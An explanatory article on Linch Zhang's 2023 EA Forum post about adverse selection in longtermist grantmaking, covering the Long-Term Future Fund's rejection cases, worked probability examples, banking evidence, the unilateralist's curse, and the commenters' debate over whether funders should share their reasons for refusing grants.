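# Linch Zhang's 2023 post on adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking

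## What did the post say, and what were its examples?

*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* by Linch (2023) warns new funders and private donors that when nobody has funded a fairly well-known project, other funders may have already examined and rejected it. Linchuan Zhang, who writes as Linch, posted it on 23 August 2023 on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism (EA) movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In practice, longtermist funders give mostly to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, above all from artificial intelligence.

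Linch was a fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), where he assessed and scored applications as a volunteer and sometimes as a contractor. He had never been an employee of Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that housed the fund, and the post gave his own opinions. He had planned a short personal note, but Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF's parent organisation, EA Funds, encouraged him to write a full post.

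### The fund and its neighbours in 2023

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants to people and projects working against catastrophic risks, especially from AI and pandemics. In 2022 it made about 250 grants totaling about $10 million, Linch wrote in a public Q&A thread, *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*. EA Funds (2023), in an appeal for donations that same week, put the year's payments at $12 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants, averaging $34,600, according to its post *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023).

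Each application had one fund manager in charge, who scored it from −5 to +5. Colleagues could add their own scores, and the fund funded the project if the average cleared a threshold. The threshold depended on how much money was available. It was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 in August 2023, so some projects rejected that August would have passed a year earlier. Nearly all the managers did this part-time, alongside other jobs.

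Money was short partly because the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had collapsed along with FTX in November 2022. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, a survey from later in 2023, estimated that this left several hundred million dollars a year less than people had expected. It also counted five new grantmakers since the start of the year, including Lightspeed Grants, which had about $5 million, and Manifund, which had about $2 million and gave budgets to "regrantors", individuals who could make grants at their own discretion. Four of the five had committed a combined $8.5 million to $9.7 million, though some of that came from donors who already supported similar work.

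The LTFF was also separating from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the area, which had supplied about 40% of the LTFF's money. Open Philanthropy replaced its direct grants with a temporary promise to give two dollars for every dollar from other donors. Linch also noted that some fairly rich donors who had previously deferred to others were thinking of choosing their own grants, and he wrote the post with them in mind.

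### The claim

Adverse selection occurs when one side of a deal knows more about quality than the other, and the better options drop out as a result. In the standard example, the owner of a used car knows whether it keeps breaking down, but the buyer doesn't and so offers a price suited to a car of middling quality. Owners of good cars find the price too low and keep them, so the cars left for sale are worse than the average car on the road. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), described how sellers of poor cars, or borrowers with weak prospects of repaying, crowd out everyone else on their side of the market. Akerlof (2003), in *Writing the "The Market for 'Lemons'"*, an essay on the paper that founded the theory, traces the worry back to horse traders, who have always had to wonder about a horse its owner is keen to sell.

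In grantmaking, the applicant knows things that the funder does not, much like the owner of a used car, but so do other funders who read the application earlier. A closer comparison is a used car that several mechanics have already inspected and decided not to buy. A new buyer who likes the car would do well to ask what they found.

The mechanics can be wrong, of course. Three economics journals turned down Akerlof's paper, two of them because they found the subject trivial and one on the strength of referee reports explaining why he was mistaken. A fourth published it, and it later won him a share of the Nobel prize. (Nobody writes essays about the papers that three journals refused correctly, so the story is no guide to how often this happens.)

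Linch's claim concerns projects that a donor hears of through normal EA channels and that existing funders such as the LTFF have not funded. He writes that there is a "decently high likelihood" that other funders have already evaluated such a project and decided that it is not worth funding, sometimes for sensitive private reasons. He does not put a number on this likelihood, and his claim does not require that those funders were right. A footnote adds that projects a donor learns of through very private networks are less likely to have applied to any of the existing funds, so the absence of a grant is weaker evidence about them.

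In the September thread, Linch told people whom the LTFF had turned down that the fund often gets decisions wrong, and that if they still believed in their project, it made sense to continue in their own time or look for money elsewhere. That is decent advice, but it also sends rejected projects to new donors. Some of the projects seeking other funders in 2023 were good, because the LTFF was trying to refer some applications that cleared its old threshold but missed the new one. Linch warned in the post itself that treating every unfunded project as adversely selected would be "quite risky", since EA funding is far from efficient and a project may lack a grant for several reasons, including that no funder has looked at it.

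### What Linch liked about having many funders

Before giving the warning, Linch listed five advantages of a more varied pool of funders. Projects and charities may become more financially stable. Different worldviews are represented. Funders become more accountable, because people may be afraid to voice justified criticism when one or two organisations hold all the money. New funders bring their own networks and may find excellent projects that others overlooked. Competition pushes everyone to be better and faster.

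He had reason to take the last of these seriously. He wrote that he had been both faster and much slower than other funders. In September he put the LTFF's response time at a median of about one month and an average of two, called this "very bad", and told donors that Manifund was probably quicker. On networks, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy estimated in the same thread that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes, so the two funders were apparently seeing mostly different people despite their close ties. EA Funds made the point about accountability in its appeal, arguing that an independent fund lets small projects disagree with Open Philanthropy without much fear for their future funding. It also named centralisation as a possible reason for donors not to give to its own funds.

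Linch called centralisation "very dangerous" and said he was not sure how to weigh that danger against adverse selection, so the post gives little support to the idea that a single funder should decide everything.

### The nine cases

The body of the post lists nine short, anonymised cases, most of them from Linch's work at the LTFF. He introduced them as grants he had seen a central funder reject, and added that other funders or private donors later paid for many of them. The cases differ a good deal in what a second funder would have had to find out and how hard that would have been.

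**An outside expert's opinion.** An academic sought funding for promising-sounding research on existential safety, which means preventing human extinction or something comparably bad. None of the fund managers knew the area, so Linch asked around until he found a respected scientist in an adjacent field. The scientist told him that the work, which the application had presented as new, was a common line of inquiry in that subfield. Another applicant wanted to re-evaluate AI safety from the perspective of an academic discipline hardly represented in it. Linch found an acquaintance in the general field whom colleagues could vouch for. The acquaintance did not know the applicant's specific subfield, but said the published work lacked rigour by the field's standard metrics.

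Neither adviser specialised in exactly what the applicant did, so their opinions fall short of a proper peer review. Their judgement about rigour is the less reliable of the two, because people in a neighbouring field can mistake an unfamiliar method for a sloppy one. Their finding about novelty is harder to dismiss because it concerns a factual claim in the application. A donor without contacts in the right department would have been unlikely to catch that problem.

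One application came with many buzzwords and a few endorsements from community members. Linch and his colleagues read about the work closely and discussed it, but still could not tell how it differed meaningfully from capabilities research (research that makes machine-learning systems more powerful). For a funder worried about AI, supporting such work is worse than wasting the money, because the grant might speed up what it is meant to guard against. Another funder with enough time and technical knowledge could have reached the same view from the same documents, but a donor who relied on the endorsements would have missed the problem. Such close reading takes time, however, and Linch (2022) had argued in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* that grantmakers should not spend long on most applications, because further digging rarely changes the decision.

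**Results of earlier grants.** The LTFF had already given one applicant a research grant but received no results, not even negative ones, and no explanation of why. The new application was promising and the applicant sounded smart. In another case, the earlier grant did produce results, but the fund managers thought they were mediocre enough that scarce money would do more good elsewhere. Linch thought this was perhaps the most common reason for refusal on his list.

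If the earlier grant and its output were public, anyone, including a second funder, could read the research and form a view. Otherwise, only the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) knew of the disappointing history. Silence after a grant raises a doubt about the person, while mediocre results mostly lower an applicant's priority, which matters less to a funder with a larger budget. The LTFF had given an example twelve days before Linch's post, in a list of fictional grants that he and Parikh based on real applications. One was $85,000 for a computer science PhD graduate whose earlier grant, for learning about machine-learning safety, had brought no substantial results. The fund placed this among the projects that it would have supported at its threshold from before November 2022 but could not afford in August 2023.

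**Competence and conduct.** Linch received an application with a note that a different longtermist funder had rejected it. He asked that funder for help and heard of serious problems with the project lead's professional competence. The field was sensitive, and a clumsy project there can do damage as well as fail. Linch learned what he needed from one enquiry, which he could make only because somebody had flagged the earlier rejection.

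In the most serious case, another LTFF manager raised rumours about an applicant whose proposal sounded promising. Linch investigated and found enough problems of integrity or character that he was not comfortable recommending a grant. He listed credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data, interpersonal harm in a professional setting and broken contractual obligations as examples of such problems, but did not say which applied here. Of the post's examples, this case would have been the hardest for a private donor to discover, because the problems did not show in the written proposal and finding them took a tip from inside the fund and then an investigation.

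Another promising application came from someone with a few "yellow flags", or mild warning signs, in their history and past work. While looking into them, Linch learned that another funder had already funded the applicant, without the same due diligence as far as he could tell. In a follow-up, he wrote that he had since checked and was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true. He called it a good example of how too much caution can have serious downsides, or even do net harm.

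Elizabeth, a commenter under the post, was glad that Linch had included this example. Because the post was about one type of error, Elizabeth had feared readers would conclude that the LTFF always had a good reason for saying no, one they would agree with if they knew it. The specific admission of having been wrong did much to ease that fear. This is only one case, and a warning sign that comes to nothing doesn't prove that checking it was a mistake. But it is the only one of the nine examples where Linch reports the outcome, and the faster funder did better.

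In the remaining case, donors thought they were following the LTFF. Several told another fund manager that they had funded something because they were confident the LTFF would fund it and they could do so more quickly. When the manager looked into these grants, the LTFF had already rejected several of the projects, and the manager doubted that others would have met its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it would make a grant. This example fits Linch's warning better than any other in the post, because the donors were relying on an opinion the fund did not hold, rather than considering its actual opinion and disagreeing. A short message to the fund might have corrected them, though its response times make their impatience easier to understand.

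### How far the cases can be trusted

Linch said that he had changed some details and merged some examples to protect the people involved, so the nine examples are not a count of applications. He chose them partly because they were relevant to the risk of harm or interesting for some other reason. If one takes his word for it, the list shows that refusals of these kinds happen, but it cannot be used to estimate how often. He said that "many" of the refused projects found money elsewhere, but did not say how many. Apart from the yellow flags that came to nothing, he gave no outcomes, so a reader cannot tell whether, for example, the project with the unoriginal research went on to do something useful.

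Anonymising the cases also removed some of what made them persuasive to Linch. He explained in the comments that he saw the application with the false claim of novelty as a matter of character rather than competence. He placed the supposed safety research that looked like capabilities work, and the publications that lacked rigour, on the border between the two. He conceded that his descriptions did not make this clear to onlookers. Someone who reads only the post would probably take all three for ordinary disagreements about research quality, on which a second funder might reasonably reach a different view.

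The post also raises a possible conflict of interest. Six days later, Linch and Parikh published the appeal asking donors to give to the LTFF, which was then competing with private giving for the same money. In the September thread, Linch guessed that the LTFF's marginal grants were at least as good as those of any other reasonably large longtermist funder, partly citing the post's remark that others had later funded many of the rejected projects. That remark supports the LTFF's case only if the rejections were correct, which the post leaves open. Linch did call the comparison low in rigour and said it was too soon to judge the newest funders. EA Funds was then working with outside investigators to evaluate past grants, but it did not mention a similar evaluation of the projects it had rejected.

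Linch wrote that the LTFF and other funders turn projects down mainly because they do not think the expected results justify the cost. Most refusals have nothing to do with hidden scandal. The year before, he had written that he would not be surprised if the fund rejected more than half of its applications at first sight because they had no plausible story for improving the long-term future. Among those it seriously considered, the usual problem was a poor fit between the person and the project, though he allowed that the fund's own poor vetting was sometimes at fault.

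## How much should an earlier refusal count against a project?

How much an earlier refusal should count depends on the reason for it, which a new funder often doesn't know. Linch gave four possible explanations for an application arriving without funding: other funders never looked at it, or they refused it for bad reasons, for reasons that don't matter to the new funder, or for good reasons.

Niki Kotsenko, commenting under Linch's post, asked how a refused proposal compares with an otherwise identical one that nobody has evaluated. Kotsenko thought this depended on what share of refusals came from a bad proposer, a bad proposal, a poor fit with the funder, or a funder running out of money. An earlier refusal would be a very strong warning if every refusal were due to a bad proposer, but no warning if they were all due to a lack of money. Poor fit might even be a good sign, since the project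 may suit its next funder better, though Kotsenko was unsure. A bad proposal has probably improved since the refusal. Kotsenko asked whether anyone had a sense of the real proportions, and nobody answered.

### A worked example

Made-up numbers can show how much the reasons matter. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications, of which 300 are good (worth funding at its bar) and 700 are weak. If it approves 70% of the good ones and 20% of the weak ones, it makes 210 good grants and 140 weak ones, so 60% of its grants are good. Its overall approval rate is 35%, not far from the Long-Term Future Fund's 30% in the year to March 2023.

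The funder has refused 90 good projects and 560 weak ones, so about 14% of the projects it refused are good, compared with 30% of the original pool. A second funder, equally accurate and with errors independent of the first's, then reviews only those refused projects. It approves 63 of the 90 good projects and 112 of the 560 weak ones, so only 36% of its grants go to good projects. With a fresh pool that was 30% good, the share would have been 60%.

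| What the second funder chooses from | Good / weak in the pool | Good / weak funded | Good share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh applications | 300 / 700 | 210 / 140 | 60% |
| Refusals | 90 / 560 | 63 / 112 | 36% |
| Refusals, without the private facts | 90 / 560 | 63 / 224 | 22% |
| Refusals, where half of all applications went unread | 195 / 630 | 137 / 126 | 52% |
| Refusals by a less accurate first funder | 120 / 490 | 84 / 98 | 46% |

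The basic result can also be worked out using odds. The first funder refuses 30% of good projects and 80% of weak ones, so a refusal multiplies the odds that a project is good by 3/8. If the second funder is an equally good judge, it approves 70% of good projects and 20% of weak ones, so its approval multiplies the odds by 3.5. Together, the refusal and the approval multiply the odds by about 1.3, so the second funder knows little more about the projects it chooses than if nobody had evaluated them.

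The 22% figure is for a second funder who doesn't know about, say, the missing results of an earlier grant, and so approves 40% of weak projects instead of 20%. If the same funder were judging fresh applications, the figure would be 43%. A private donor who judges the written proposal and has nobody to ask is in roughly this position.

The 52% figure applies when the first funder turned away 500 applications unread, because it lacked the money or they were outside its remit. Those 500 are as good as the original pool and are mixed in with the projects it refused on merit, so the second funder does almost as well as it would with fresh applications. The LTFF's rising threshold in 2023 had a similar but milder effect, because the fund had read the applications it refused.

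In the last row, the first funder approves 60% of good projects and 30% of weak ones. Some evidence suggests that real judgements are noisy. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), six researchers, including Linch, each spent an hour or two estimating the relative value of 15 research documents. Their answers varied a lot, and the same person often answered similar comparisons differently when they were posed in another way. Valuing a finished document differs from deciding on a grant, but a single refusal probably deserves less weight than a careful-sounding reason would suggest.

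Whether the second funder should go ahead depends on how much good projects are worth as well as on these percentages. If all grants are the same size and weak projects achieve nothing, a fresh pool breaks even when good projects are worth 1.7 times their cost. For refused projects the figure is 2.8 times, or 4.6 times without the private facts. A funder who thinks good projects are worth ten times their cost can fund many weak ones and still do better than break even, provided that the weak ones only waste money.

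### The winner's curse

In an auction where every bidder has to guess what an item is worth, the highest bidder is likely to be somebody who guessed too high. Economists call this the winner's curse. Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, applied it to grants in a post of advice to a new grantmaker. ("LARPing" means live-action role-playing, and many of the post's points are, by its own description, a priori observations and not lessons from experience.)

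If another funder would have paid for a project, a new funder's grant changes little, because the project would have gone ahead anyway. The grant determines whether the project happens only if every other funder declined. Insofar as those funders knew something the new funder doesn't, their refusals are evidence against the project, and the new funder should lower its estimate of the project's value before deciding. Choosing only projects that everyone likes doesn't solve the problem, because the new funder's money would then mostly replace somebody else's.

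Stein-Perlman suggests checking with the grantmakers or experts who might have the missing information. He adds that this doesn't always work, since part of their view may be secret or take too long to explain. He also thinks that in some areas nobody is paying attention and excellent opportunities go unfunded. The winner's curse is weak in those areas because other funders haven't evaluated the projects.

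### New banks and rejected borrowers

Nobody appears to have measured this effect in longtermist grantmaking, but banks face a similar problem and keep better records. In *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, Shaffer (1997) built a model much like the example above. Good and bad borrowers apply to a bank, which judges them imperfectly, and those it rejects apply to the next bank, which cannot tell that they have already been rejected. Each round of rejection leaves a worse group of applicants. New banks should suffer most, because their early customers include a backlog of people the established banks turned down. New grantmakers, the audience Linch was writing for, are in much the same position.

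Shaffer tested this with nearly half a million quarterly observations of US commercial banks from 1986 to 1995. Banks wrote off fewer loans than average in their first year, probably because the loans had not had time to go bad. From the third year to the sixth, they wrote off about twice as much as mature banks, and their losses did not approach the normal level until the tenth year.

Inexperience could also explain this pattern. Shaffer thought this unlikely because regulators require a new bank to have experienced people in key positions, but experienced managers at a new bank may still lend too freely to win customers. Among mature banks, losses on commercial loans were higher in cities with more banks, but losses on consumer loans were not. Shaffer suggested that this might be because consumer lenders use the same credit bureaus. The results fit the theory and suggest that the disadvantage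 of being new can last for years, though the data could not rule out other causes.

In one of Shaffer's calculations, 20 banks each classify 90% of borrowers correctly, with independent errors. A bad borrower who applies to all of them has an 88% chance of getting a loan from at least one. A single test shared by all 20 banks would produce the same rate of losses if it were right only about 53% of the time. Many careful but separate judges can therefore screen poorly as a group when an applicant needs only one approval.

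Household incomes nevertheless grew faster in cities with more banks. Shaffer could not show that the additional lending caused this, but the finding is a reason not to judge a system with many funders by its failures alone, since such a system also funds more of the good applicants.

### Projects that could do harm

An overoptimistic bidder mostly loses its own money. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described a similar problem for actions that affect everybody. Suppose *N* well-meaning people can each take an action alone. Each estimates its value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, and each person has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good, the probability that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

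In their main example, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person would mistakenly act about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. The harmful action happens because the most optimistic person decides for everyone, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action.

A harmful project that needs only one grant to start fits this model, since the funders who refused it cannot stop another from funding it. Linch had this in mind when he warned against always funding projects that look good on their own merits.

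Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. They can each adjust their estimate by asking what the action would be worth if they were the most optimistic person in the group. Or they can accept the group's decision, for example a majority vote, even if they still disagree. A funder who can't reach the others can still adjust its estimate, because that requires only a rough idea of how many others there are. In a version of the model where actions are as likely to be good as bad, each person should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 when there are two people, and above 1 when there are four.

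One objection is that mavericks have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US military situation in Vietnam was, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also concede that if a group is already too reluctant to act alone, more conformity will make things worse.

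AI safety funders may be such a group, at least where the only risk is to their money. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) complains of "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay so that it can keep its own money. Linch's list omits this possibility. Several funders may have liked a project, but a newcomer would see only that none of them had funded it.

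### Is grantmaking like seed investing?

Austin Chen, who helps to run Manifund, commented on Linch's post that the examples had made him slightly more inclined to check with other funders, but he doubted that Manifund should put significant resources into the problem. He contrasted admitting a class at Harvard, where a few bad choices lower the quality of the whole group, with seed investing, where a single Facebook pays for 99 failures. He thought longtermist funding was more like seed investing, though he acknowledged that its results are much harder to measure and that a record with few bad grants might help with fundraising.

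Jeff Kaufman objected that a seed investor can lose only the money invested, while a grant can do much more damage. It might fund outreach by someone combative and unconvincing, or a person who will use poor judgement about dangerous information.

Chen had often heard this argument and partly agreed with it, but he thought its importance depended on how good the best projects are and how bad the worst are. He gave two hypothetical sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1000, four are worth −100 each, and the other 95 are worth about zero, so funding them all yields +600. In the second, two projects are worth +1000 each and three are worth −1000 each, so funding them all yields −1000.

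Suppose a funder screened out half of the good projects and three quarters of the harmful ones. On average, this would leave +400 in the set with mild harms, which is worse than funding everything. In the set with severe harms, it would leave +250, which is 1,250 better than funding everything. Chen and Kaufman could therefore agree on the arithmetic but disagree about grantmaking, since they may differ on how harmful the worst projects are.

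But Chen's figures leave out the cost of the 95 duds. If every grant costs 5 units, funding the whole set yields +100 when harms are mild, while the screen yields +155 if it also stops half of the duds. When money is as short as it was in 2023, careful selection may be worthwhile even if no project does serious harm.

Chen's intuition was that the best projects do much more good than the worst ones do harm, and that they often don't look promising at first. His example was Manifold, his prediction-market company, which "looked pretty sketchy" when it applied for a grant from the blogger Scott Alexander. Two other programmes turned it down, but Alexander funded it. This shows that funders can miss good projects, which Linch had never denied. However, Chen chose his own company as the example after it had succeeded.

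Manifund has since offered a larger example. In August 2023 its regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new AI safety research group that later merged into Resolution. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave Resolution $160 million. Manifund credits 20% of that to Timaeus and divides it by the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. This return measures money raised rather than good done, so it mostly shows that a later funder was enthusiastic. Manifund also presents Timaeus as a project that it reached first, which supports funding projects quickly but is weak evidence on whether to overrule another funder's refusal.

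Another Manifund grant raised both worries that Chen was inclined to play down. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review for Manifund, Richardson discusses a $200,000 grant to the research organisation Epoch AI for a confidential AI benchmark. The regrantor had said that Epoch had other funding, but none for this project. Richardson wondered whether Epoch's leaders and previous funders thought the benchmark less valuable than Epoch's other work, and feared it might speed up AI capabilities. He said he had low confidence in his opinions, and Chen added that Manifund was not calling such grants bad.

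Stein-Perlman suggests a rule for small grants that takes Kaufman's objection into account. A funder should make the grant if the project is within its remit and seems great, and if it is hard to imagine regretting the grant much more than burning the money. He adds that many small opportunities in his own area probably fail this test because they carry a substantial risk of harm.

### Copied refusals and shared mistakes

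Several refusals are strong evidence against a project only if the funders decided independently. In the worked example, 27 of the 475 projects that two funders independently refuse are good, or about 6%. If the second funder copies the first, the share stays at 14%, no matter how many other funders do the same.

Some funders do seem to copy each other's decisions. Dawn Drescher, a co-founder of the funding platform AI Safety Impact Markets, wrote under Linch's post that she had heard funders reason that if a project was in the LTFF's area and the LTFF hadn't funded it, there was probably something wrong with it. These funders may not know whether the LTFF ever saw the project. If five of them pass on it for this reason, a donor might count a single LTFF refusal five times, even though that refusal may never have happened.

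Michael Dickens concluded from this that, as a general rule, a newcomer should defer more in a field where most people do a lot of independent checking, and check more in one where people mostly defer to each other. He thought EA grantmakers might mostly check independently. His impression was that venture capitalists defer a lot, since most want to see that somebody else has invested first. He added that there is presumably some balance between deferring and checking.

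Kotsenko connected this to Grossman and Stiglitz's argument about financial markets in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, nobody could profit from research. Since research is costly, people would stop doing it, and prices would no longer reflect the information. A market can therefore settle only where prices are wrong enough for the profits from research to cover its cost. Similarly, the more thoroughly other funders investigate, the less there is to find by repeating their work.

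The comparison with traders is imperfect, because a trader who discovers something can keep the profit. A funder that spends a week investigating an applicant does all the work, while other funders benefit by following its decision. Funders may therefore check less than would be best for them as a group.

Funders who rely on each other are also more likely to make the same mistakes. Linch pointed out that well-coordinated grantmakers might have this problem, and that a network of independent ones could improve the odds for unusual but great projects. In the worked example, the independent second funder supports 63 of the 90 good projects that the first one refused, but also makes 112 weak grants. A second funder with all the same opinions as the first would support none of the refused projects, good or weak. Funders may end up with the same opinions without deliberately coordinating, just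 because they trust the same advisers.

### Joel Becker's grants

Some regrantors looked for projects that other funders had passed over. Manifund launched its regranting programme in mid-2023, and Austin Chen (2023, *Manifund*) announced Joel Becker as a new regrantor that July. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, an appeal for donations, lists two of Becker's grants among the greatest successes.

In October 2023 Becker gave $7,200 to Robert Long, a researcher on AI consciousness who had projects ready to start but was unsure whether he should ask for money. The grant paid for five weeks of his time. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out welfare evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The project's lack of funding was very weak evidence against it, because Long had barely begun to ask.

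Becker also funded ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology that then ran part-time on $35,000 a year. In a comment that Richardson quotes, he said philanthropists were scared to touch China, partly because they lacked expertise and partly for political reasons. Those reasons had little to do with the quality of the work, so a funder who didn't share them could largely ignore them. Becker and another regrantor, Evan Hubinger, gave about $37,000 in total. According to Manifund, this was ChinaTalk's first outside funding, and the newsletter now has five full-time staff.

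Manifund chose these cases because they went well, so they can't show how Becker's grants did on average. Neither story describes another funder studying the work closely and judging it inadequate. The cases therefore support seeking out neglected projects more than they support overruling a considered refusal.

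## Should funders tell each other why they said no?

A new funder would have to guess much less if earlier funders published their reasons for refusing a project. Linch argued that publishing these reasons was often unwise or impractical for the LTFF, and sometimes plainly unethical.

### Why funders keep refusals to themselves

Assessments can contain private information that the fund can't share, even with other funders. Explanations take time to write and can make enemies, and a funder that publicly criticises someone it has just turned down may seem to be "punching down". The decisions are also highly subjective, and Linch did not want to make them look more solid than they were. Published refusals can encourage funders to copy each other. Promising people might also not apply if a failed application could lead to public criticism.

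Linch's remaining point describes a communication gap more than a reason for secrecy. Other funders often don't think to ask whether the LTFF has turned a project down, and rejected applicants don't always mention it.

Explaining every rejection would have taken the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) considerable time. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that it received 211 applications in 2020 and funded 34, which leaves 177 without a grant. The same subtraction gives 615 for the year to March 2023. Oliver Habryka, another fund manager, estimated in the September thread that the LTFF ran on the equivalent of about 1.5 full-time staff. If a full-time year is 2,000 hours, spending an hour explaining each of those 615 decisions would have taken about a fifth of the fund's working time.

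The effect on who applies is harder to guess. Publishing reasons for rejections might improve the pool, because people with something to hide have the most to fear from it. But it might also deter good researchers with secure jobs, who can choose not to apply, just as owners of good used cars can choose not to sell. Linch had no figures on which effect is larger.

### A private channel

Scott Alexander accepted that funders can't publish information about applicants, but asked why they shouldn't have a private Slack channel. A funder considering a grant to "John Smith" could ask anyone with thoughts about him to send a private message. Only that funder would see the answers, so one bad opinion wouldn't automatically reach every funder. But everyone in the channel would still learn that John Smith was looking for money.

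Linch replied that "we're working on something like this", but some logistical and legal details still had to be settled. He thought it could include the LTFF, its sister fund the EA Infrastructure Fund, Open Philanthropy's longtermist staff, Lightspeed and Manifund, and maybe a few European groups such as Longview and Effective Giving. He wanted longtermist non-profits to talk to each other by default, but he didn't think they could coordinate systematically with academic groups, government bodies or individual rich donors, even though he had written the post partly with wealthy individuals in mind.

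Caleb Parikh added that the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had already been sharing information "semi-systematically for about a year". Data protection and the sensitivity of such messages still made this hard for most applications. Consent can solve part of the problem. In an earlier question session, *Long term future fund ask us anything*, a fund manager said the LTFF sometimes forwarded applications to other funders with the applicant's permission. Applicants have good reason to agree to this, since it could get them funded, but much less reason to let a funder pass on a warning.

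Sharing also conflicted with the LTFF's wish to become more independent. Linch said in September that he might ask Open Philanthropy to briefly explain its decision on a technical project, for example in biosecurity, because its staff often knew key facts that he didn't. In the same answer, he said he expected to let its judgements influence him less. Parikh was meanwhile working out how to refer applications to Open Philanthropy when the LTFF liked them but couldn't afford to fund them, without creating any obligation to evaluate them.

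### What a check costs

Austin Chen of Manifund thought checks with other funders were worthwhile for large grants, say above $50,000. He thought that checks on smaller grants could take too much of the grantmakers' time, and that every extra step makes applicants wait longer. The LTFF's average grant of $34,600 was below that threshold.

Checking with other funders is easier for those that work in rounds, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which had two a year. They can send out one list of 40 potential grantees and ask whether anybody sees red flags. The LTFF and Manifund took applications continuously, so each enquiry interrupted somebody's other work. Manifund had checked with the LTFF or Lightspeed on only 2 of its roughly 20 grants, mostly because it didn't want to bother them too much.

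Asking more people also means waiting for the slowest of them, who may be ill or on holiday. Chen suggested that a funder could announce that it would approve a grant in 48 hours unless it heard otherwise, though he acknowledged that picking a deadline would be hard. If each of five funders has an 80% chance of answering in time, all five will do so only about a third of the time. Otherwise, the funder would have to treat silence as approval, which is risky if someone who hasn't answered knows about a problem.

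A threshold based only on grant size can miss small projects that might do harm. Two years later, tlevin proposed a fuller test in a comment on *Announcing Manival* (Nottingham, 2025), a post about a grant-evaluation tool that Manifund was building. Tlevin would worry more about adverse selection when the sum is large, the person or organisation has been around for a while, or the project is risky. Big funders are more likely to have missed small grants altogether, and paying one person to do a project is usually less risky than setting them up to run an organisation. For donations of six figures or more in these cases, tlevin encouraged donors to check with professional grantmakers and pointed them to Open Philanthropy's advisory service for private donors.

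Chen had not changed his mind. He told tlevin that the money wasted or impact lost through adverse selection was probably negligible compared with the potential gains from growing the field, though he wasn't very confident. He was more concerned about a shortage of great projects, too little money ready to be given, and slow, unclear feedback on results. Tlevin agreed that these were bigger problems, but thought adverse selection deserved some attention because funders can do something about it.

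### Yellow's objection

A commenter called Yellow thought the reasons against publishing refusals were sensible, but that they applied equally to sharing refusals privately. A remark too confidential to publish is probably too confidential to share with a group of funders. If it would be unfair for a powerful funder to criticise an applicant in public, it is hard to see why doing so behind the applicant's back is fairer. Yellow thought information would rarely be too sensitive to publish but suitable for what the thread came to call a "whisper network".

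Sharing criticism privately may make some of the problems worse. An applicant can answer a public criticism, and an onlooker who knows better can correct it, but neither may know that a private one exists. A handful of funders supplied most of the money in this area, so one mistaken opinion could lead every funder to reject an applicant without the applicant learning why. Applicants who fear that a funder will spread negative information may also find private sharing more alarming than public sharing. Yellow suggested that it might be "basically fine" to let a negative judgement disappear when it is too trivial to write up or tell the applicant.

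Yellow then went through Linch's nine cases and concluded that most called for either a public statement or an independent decision by the next funder. Yellow put the three that depended on judgements of research quality in the second group, and thought it would be bad for such opinions to spread, especially those from "just an acquaintance".

Yellow wanted funders to say publicly when a large grant had produced little, to account for their own spending rather than to attack the grantee. Yellow thought someone who failed once with a small grant should get to try again elsewhere, as in any other profession. Repeated failure would justify a private warning, and an apparent scam would call for a public one. Funders should also openly denounce plagiarism and faked data. The case for private messages was strongest for vaguer worries about character, but Yellow asked why others should rely on concerns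 that nobody had properly verified. Yellow accepted a private check without reservation only for donors who gave because they expected the LTFF to give too, and who only needed to ask whether it had.

Yellow's argument is strong on confidentiality and copying. It is weaker on the effort involved, because a funder can answer a question about one applicant in a few minutes, and only has to when somebody asks. Yellow also overlooks that accusing someone publicly requires much more certainty than turning them down. A fund manager who thinks there is a 30% chance that an applicant faked data has good reason to refuse the grant, but shouldn't announce the suspicion publicly. The next funder would want to know about it and may have no way of discovering it alone. So the middle ground that Yellow considered rare may cover a good share of serious conduct cases, since evidence of misconduct is often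 incomplete and witnesses may not want to speak publicly.

### Two lists of what to share

Tiresias, another commenter, thought Yellow had made good points and tried to distinguish what funders may share with each other from what they may not. Linch replied with a longer list of his own.

| What the first funder knows | Tiresias | Linch |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal missed its funding bar | Keep private | Keep private |
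| An earlier grant went badly, and the output is public | Share, if the funder evaluated it directly | Keep private, especially if the second funder knows the field |
| An earlier grant went badly, and the output is private | Share, if the funder evaluated it directly | Share |
| An expert in a related field was unimpressed | Keep private | Share, if the field is outside the second funder's expertise |
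| There are concerns about conduct | Share, if reasonably verified | Share the information if there is consent, otherwise only the judgement |
| The applicant explained something in confidence | Not covered | Keep private |
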